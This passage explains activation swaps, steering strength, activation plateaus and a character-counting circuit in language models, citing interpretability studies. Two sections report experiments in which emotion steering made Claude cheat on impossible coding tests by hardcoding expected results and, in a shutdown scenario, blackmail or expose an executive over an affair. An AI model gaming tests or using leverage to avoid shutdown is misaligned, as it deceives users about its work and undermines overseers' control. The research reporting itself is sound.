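1. Find two inputs on which the feature has clearly different strengths, such as 8 and 5.
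2. Run the first input and move its activation along the feature's direction by the difference, here by −3. Leave everything else alone, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.
3. Record the probabilities or the log-odds, and not just the answer.
4. Repeat the swap with an input on which the feature is off, to confirm that the feature affects the output at all.

The next table gives the probability of "yes" under three possible response functions. Before the intervention, the strength is 8 and the probability is 0.98 in all three cases.

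| New strength | Only on or off matters | Only above or below 4 matters | Every difference matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ablation) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 (swap) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| 5 (swap) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 10 (clamped) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Ablation gives the same result in all three columns, and clamping nearly does. The swaps separate them. A single pair isn't enough, because swapping in 5 doesn't distinguish the first two columns. Nor is the answer alone, because the last two columns give "no" at 0 and 3 and "yes" at 5 and 10. (The next section covers experiments that vary the strength over a whole range.)

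An unchanged output is convincing evidence of a yes-or-no variable only if the output could have changed. When other features already make "yes" almost certain, even a strongly graded feature will barely alter the probability of "yes", so the base inputs should include some on which the model is undecided. The experimenter should also look at each pair separately before averaging, since increases on some inputs can cancel decreases on others. Because feature directions overlap, moving along the France direction also moves the activation slightly along the Paris direction. A change in the output therefore shows that the amount of movement matters, but some of the effect may come from the Paris feature.

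The same test would work for the price task. An experimenter could use two prompts in which the price is well below the upper bound but clears the lower bound by 10 cents in one and by 3 dollars in the other, and swap between them the coordinates that Wu and colleagues matched to "above the lower bound". If the coordinates hold only a yes or a no, the swap will leave the log-odds of "Yes" unchanged. If they hold a margin, and a narrower margin lowers Alpaca's log-odds of "Yes", the swap will raise the log-odds for the 10-cent prompt and lower them for the 3-dollar prompt, even though Alpaca may answer "Yes" every time.

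## When does the exact strength of a feature make a difference?

A swap compares two strengths at a time. To trace a response function over a whole range, experimenters usually *steer* the model by adding a multiple of one direction to its activations as it runs. The activation *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction and α is the steering strength.

The steering strength α is added to the feature's natural strength, which is the strength the text gave it. Suppose a model's answer switches when a feature's strength passes 4. If the feature's natural strength is 3, an α slightly above 1 switches the answer. If its natural strength is 0, α has to exceed 4. Because natural strength varies across inputs, the share of switched answers rises gradually with α. A smooth curve of averages is therefore weak evidence for a graded variable unless the experimenter also looks at single inputs.

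### Steering towards an emotion

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found directions for emotion concepts such as "desperate" and "calm" in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over short stories about characters who feel it, then subtracted the average across emotions. They steered with these directions while Claude worked on seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass. Claude could admit this or cheat, for example by writing the expected results into the program. Here α is a fraction of the typical length of an activation:

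| Direction | Cheating at α = −0.1 | Cheating at α = +0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | about 5% | about 70% |
| Calm | about 65% | about 10% |

These averages mix seven tasks, but the researchers also give figures for one of them, which asks for a program that sums a list impossibly fast. Claude cheated 30% of the time without steering, 100% of the time with a push of 0.05 towards "desperate", and never with the same push in the opposite direction. The task was the same each time, so the push changed the probability of cheating on a single input. The merging rule therefore keeps all three strengths separate, and a two-valued variable isn't enough even for this one task. Three points are too few to show whether the probability changes gradually or in steps between them.

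Human readers also notice differences of degree. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), people rated the emotional intensity of texts that a model wrote at steering strengths from 0 to 0.35:

| Target emotion | Average rating at 0 | Average rating at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
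| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Joy peaked at 4.63 at a strength of 0.30 and then dropped. Surprise barely changed, so for that effect the tested strengths can almost be treated as a single value, and the direction hardly counts as a cause. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) used directions derived from SAE features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. In those models too, stronger steering generally raised the score for the intended emotion.

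### One push, several response functions

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the shape such curves should have. In its simplified model, steering multiplies each word's probability by exp(α*M*) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. *M* measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much likelier the word is in texts about the concept than in the comparison texts.

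Suppose a vocabulary has only three words and the concept is France. *M* is 2 for "Paris", 1 for "wine" and 0 for "rice", and their starting probabilities are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90 respectively.

| α | "Paris" | "wine" | Either French word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.163 |
| 2 | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.574 |
| 4 | 0.837 | 0.138 | 0.975 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 1.000 |

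The probability of a French word follows an S-curve, so each strength gives a different probability and no two strengths merge. The probability of "wine" rises and then falls as "Paris" becomes more likely. If the effect is the probability of "wine", a push of 0.5 merges with a push of 4 because both give the same probability.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues then tested eleven real language models on twelve concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics. They found the same shapes, with some exceptions. To measure how often a concept appeared, they sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every strength and had another model judge them. They also measured how well the steered models predicted ordinary text:

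| Effect | Shape of the curve | What merges |
|---|---|---|
| How often the concept appears | Mostly an S-curve | Nothing in the rising part |
| Probability of one related word | Usually a rise and a fall | A weak push with a strong one |
| Loss on ordinary text | A U around zero, levelling off far out | Roughly, small pushes of equal size in opposite directions |

The U shape follows from their formula for the loss, whose first nonzero term is proportional to α². Near zero, the proportional variable for the loss is therefore roughly the size of the push, regardless of direction. Direction also matters for how often the concept appears.

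### Strengths that ordinary text may never produce

Steering often stops working when it is very strong. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to impersonations of famous people, with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 graded the responses. On average, the target trait grew stronger at first, peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then weakened. Coherence and relevance kept falling as the coefficient rose, almost to zero. A few traits, mostly related to formatting, kept benefiting from stronger steering.

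If the trait score is the only effect considered, a push that is too weak is grouped with one that is too strong. Adding coherence as a second effect separates them, because only the weak push leaves the text readable. The coefficient at which the trait score peaks also depends partly on the quality of the direction. When Bas and Novak built a direction for a vegan persona from more examples, it worked at higher coefficients.

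Claude's behaviour can also reverse while the text stays readable. In another of Sofroniew and colleagues' tests, Claude faces being shut down and knows of an executive's affair, which it could use for blackmail. Steering towards "angry" made blackmail more frequent up to a strength of about 0.025 and less frequent beyond that. At 0.1, Claude revealed the affair to the whole company, so it could no longer use it as a threat. The effect "no blackmail" therefore covers both restraint and angry disclosure. A more detailed effect, such as what Claude does with the information, would distinguish them.

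At extreme strengths the curves level off because a language model rescales its activation to a standard length just before the output. If the push along the feature's direction is enormous, it makes up almost all of the rescaled activation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probabilities of the next word then approach fixed values that don't depend on the prompt. All sufficiently large strengths therefore have nearly the same effect, but the same would be true for a meaningless direction. Counting them would add a class to the proportional variable that doesn't reflect how the model uses the feature in ordinary text.

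The same direction can also need a different push in a different setting. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared ordinary chat with an agent setting, in which the model works through several steps and calls software tools. These are the strengths that gave half the maximum effect when steering induced a behaviour:

| Model | Chat | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8 | 5.9 |
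| Qwen2.5 3B | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.0 | 20.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2,320 | 1,434 |

The units differ between models, so strengths can be compared only within a row. For Qwen2.5 7B, a push of 25 is below the halfway point in chat and above it in the agent setting. A variable with its cut at 33 would put that push in the wrong group for the agent. Recording the exact push and keeping a separate law for each setting avoids this error and gives the portability that Hitchcock wanted from the weight of a picture. The sample is small, and Qwen2.5 3B shows no clear shift. Pinto also excluded from the conclusions the result for inducing the behaviour in OLMo-2 7B, because the curve in the agent setting rose to 0.995 at a strength of 30 and fell to about zero at 43.

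Strengths also seem to vary by degrees without steering. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude messages such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and varied only the number, from safe to dangerous doses. Activation along the emotion directions changed with the dose. Swapping the strengths between two such messages, as described earlier, would show whether natural differences of that size affect the reply.

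### Plateaus around natural activations

Small changes to an activation often have almost no effect on the output. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts that differ only in their last word and stored the model's activation for that word after the first layer. They then moved in a straight line from one activation to the other and measured how much the output had changed at 50 points along the line.

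In Qwen2-0.5B, the curve between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in" was flat, then jumped, then was flat again. The curve between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust" was nearly straight. Each curve shows the change as a share of the total for its pair, so a straight line can represent a small total change. Across unrelated prompts, the jump was steeper in larger models and after more training, and untrained models had nearly straight curves. Several other model families showed similar results, but Gemma did not.

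Two nearly flat stretches with a jump between them look like a binary variable if one ignores their slight slopes. But moving along the line from one prompt's activation to another's changes many features at once, so the jump isn't the threshold of a single feature. Only the activations at the two ends of the line come from real text.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes earlier work that found plateaus around activations that a model produces from text, but not around random points. Suppose the France feature has a strength of 3 in one text and 6 in another, and each activation is on its own plateau. Changing 3 to 3.2 or 6 to 5.8 then makes little difference, but 3 and 6 may still have quite different effects. So plateaus justify ignoring small differences around the values that occur in text, but they don't show that the feature has only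 two values.

How flat a plateau looks depends on the layer at which one measures the effect. *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge*, a study of GPT-2 Large, found that each successive layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the jump. Two activations can therefore have distinct effects one layer later but nearly the same effect on the final output. When the researchers held the outputs of the MLP blocks fixed along the line, the plateaus disappeared. Doing the same to the attention blocks made little difference. Some pairs of prompts showed no plateau.

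Plateaus might exist because the network filters out noise. When a network has more features than neurons, the features interfere with each other, and in theory the network should suppress that interference while preserving real features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this on six models. They gradually rotated an activation, without changing its length, towards either a direction that represents a concept, such as gender or wealth, or a mixture of two such directions. They then recorded the angle at which the change in a late layer passed a set threshold.

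If only the overall size of a disturbance mattered, a mixture of two equally sensitive directions would reach the threshold at the same angle as either one alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe departures from this pattern with an exponent *p*, which is 2 when only size matters. They measured about 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random ones. By their formula, a value of 2.3 means that an even mixture has to go about 5% further than a pure direction to reach the threshold. SAE directions, which they tested in Gemma 2 9B, gave smaller values than concept directions, but still above 2.

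The networks do seem to respond differently to some directions, which gives some support to the idea that weak, scattered scores are noise an SAE can discard. But the difference is slight, and it doesn't show where a feature's threshold should lie. The plateaus also weren't perfectly flat. In the Gemma 2 9B example that the paper shows in detail, pushing towards wealth or gender changed the late layer more than pushing in a random direction did, at every angle and for most inputs. The strict rule would therefore still separate the strengths unless a tolerance were added.

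### How Claude counts the characters in a line

Emails, source code and scanned books often break their lines at a fixed width. To predict such a break, a language model has to compute the number of characters in the current line, the line width and the length of the next word from a list of tokens without any layout. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

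Suppose the line width is 50 characters and the next word is "aluminum.", which takes ten characters including the space before it. The word fits if the line already has 40 characters or fewer, so the proportional variable for this decision has two values, with the cut just above 40. If the next word is "tin.", which takes five, the cut moves to just above 45. Across all words and widths, there is a cut between every two neighbouring character counts. So although each decision is a yes or no, a variable that is enough for all the correct decisions must distinguish every count.

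When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between them. The position along this curve gives the count, rather than the strength of a single feature growing along one direction. A straight-line fit still predicts the count very well, explaining 98.5% of its variance.

To keep 150 counts clearly apart on a straight line, the network would need very long activations at the far end, and rescaling would squeeze the counts together again. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart while all the activations have similar lengths. It also lets the network rotate the count to line up with the width, which helps it compare the two.

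The researchers' dictionary of features describes the same curve in pieces. Ten features respond to the count, each over its own range. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider at higher counts. For most counts, two features are active at once. An invented pair shows how their strengths can give the position. Feature A peaks at 45 and feature B at 55, and each falls steadily to zero over ten characters on either side:

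| Count | Strength of A | Strength of B | On/off description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 0.8 | 0.2 | both on |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | both on |
| 53 | 0.2 | 0.8 | both on |

The two strengths together give the exact count. Binarizing them leaves a range of possible counts about ten characters wide, which is too coarse to tell, for many words, whether they will fit. The strength of A alone isn't enough, because A also has a strength of 0.5 at a count of 40. The variable that makes the difference is therefore spread over neighbouring features.

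With their strengths included, the ten features reproduce the real curve closely, apart from slight kinks. The features then describe it in nearly as much detail as the curve itself, and lose that detail only when someone discards the strengths. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in much the same way. They still regard the pieces as a "complexity tax", since one curve is simpler to reason about than ten overlapping features. Woodward makes a similar point about economy with Sophie's shades of red.

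To test whether the curve affects the output, they took the prompt with "aluminum.", whose last line has 42 characters, and replaced the part of the activation that represents 42 with the average for another count. Changing only the six dimensions changed whether Claude broke the line. Deleting those dimensions made predictions much worse where a line break came next, but hardly affected them elsewhere. The inserted values are averages over real text, so they avoid the extreme strengths used in many steering experiments.

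The network's estimate of the count is imprecise. Classifiers that read the count from the activations after an early layer were typically off by about five characters. Every count matters for breaking lines correctly, but Claude's behavior depends on where its activations fall on the curve, which only approximates the true count.

Later components merge and separate values much as components A and B did earlier. Several attention heads (parts of an attention block) compare the count with the line width. One head gives similar outputs when 5 characters remain and when 17 remain, but others respond most strongly at other distances from the end of the line, so the heads' combined output distinguishes 5 from 17.

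The yes-or-no division appears only near the end of the network. There, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions, and a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The boundary depends on the difference between two graded quantities, so a fixed threshold on the character count alone could not replace it.

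### Ranked levels without distances

In the simplest case, an ordinal feature would have the staircase response described earlier. The character count has an order, but it isn't ordinal in this sense. Whether a ten-character word fits depends on the distance between the count and the width, so the computation requires distances as well as ranks. The features cover wider ranges at higher counts, so the network represents those counts less sharply, but this doesn't mean that it ignores how far apart they are.

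Gurnee and colleagues point to similar curves for the years of the twentieth century, dates in the year and colours arranged by hue. A curve like this shows that the network stores these values in order. To test whether later layers use only the order, one would have to move an activation along the curve without changing its rank and see whether the output stays the same. Dates and hues run in a circle, so they have neighbours but no lowest or highest value.

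A variable can also have several values with no ranking among them. Janiak and colleagues took the activations of three prompts in OLMo-7B and mapped the model's outputs across the plane through those three activations. In the trained model, the plane divided into regions with sharp borders. The output hardly changed within each region, and nothing placed the regions in order along a scale.

The emotion ratings come closer to ranked levels, since readers could tell a slightly fearful text from a very fearful one. But the ratings are averages, and averaging can smooth over jumps that occur in single texts. To find real levels, an experimenter would have to vary the strength in small steps on a single input and look for at least three flat stretches with jumps between them. An S-curve has only two flat stretches, one at each end, so any divisions within its rising middle would depend on the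 tolerance the experimenter chose.
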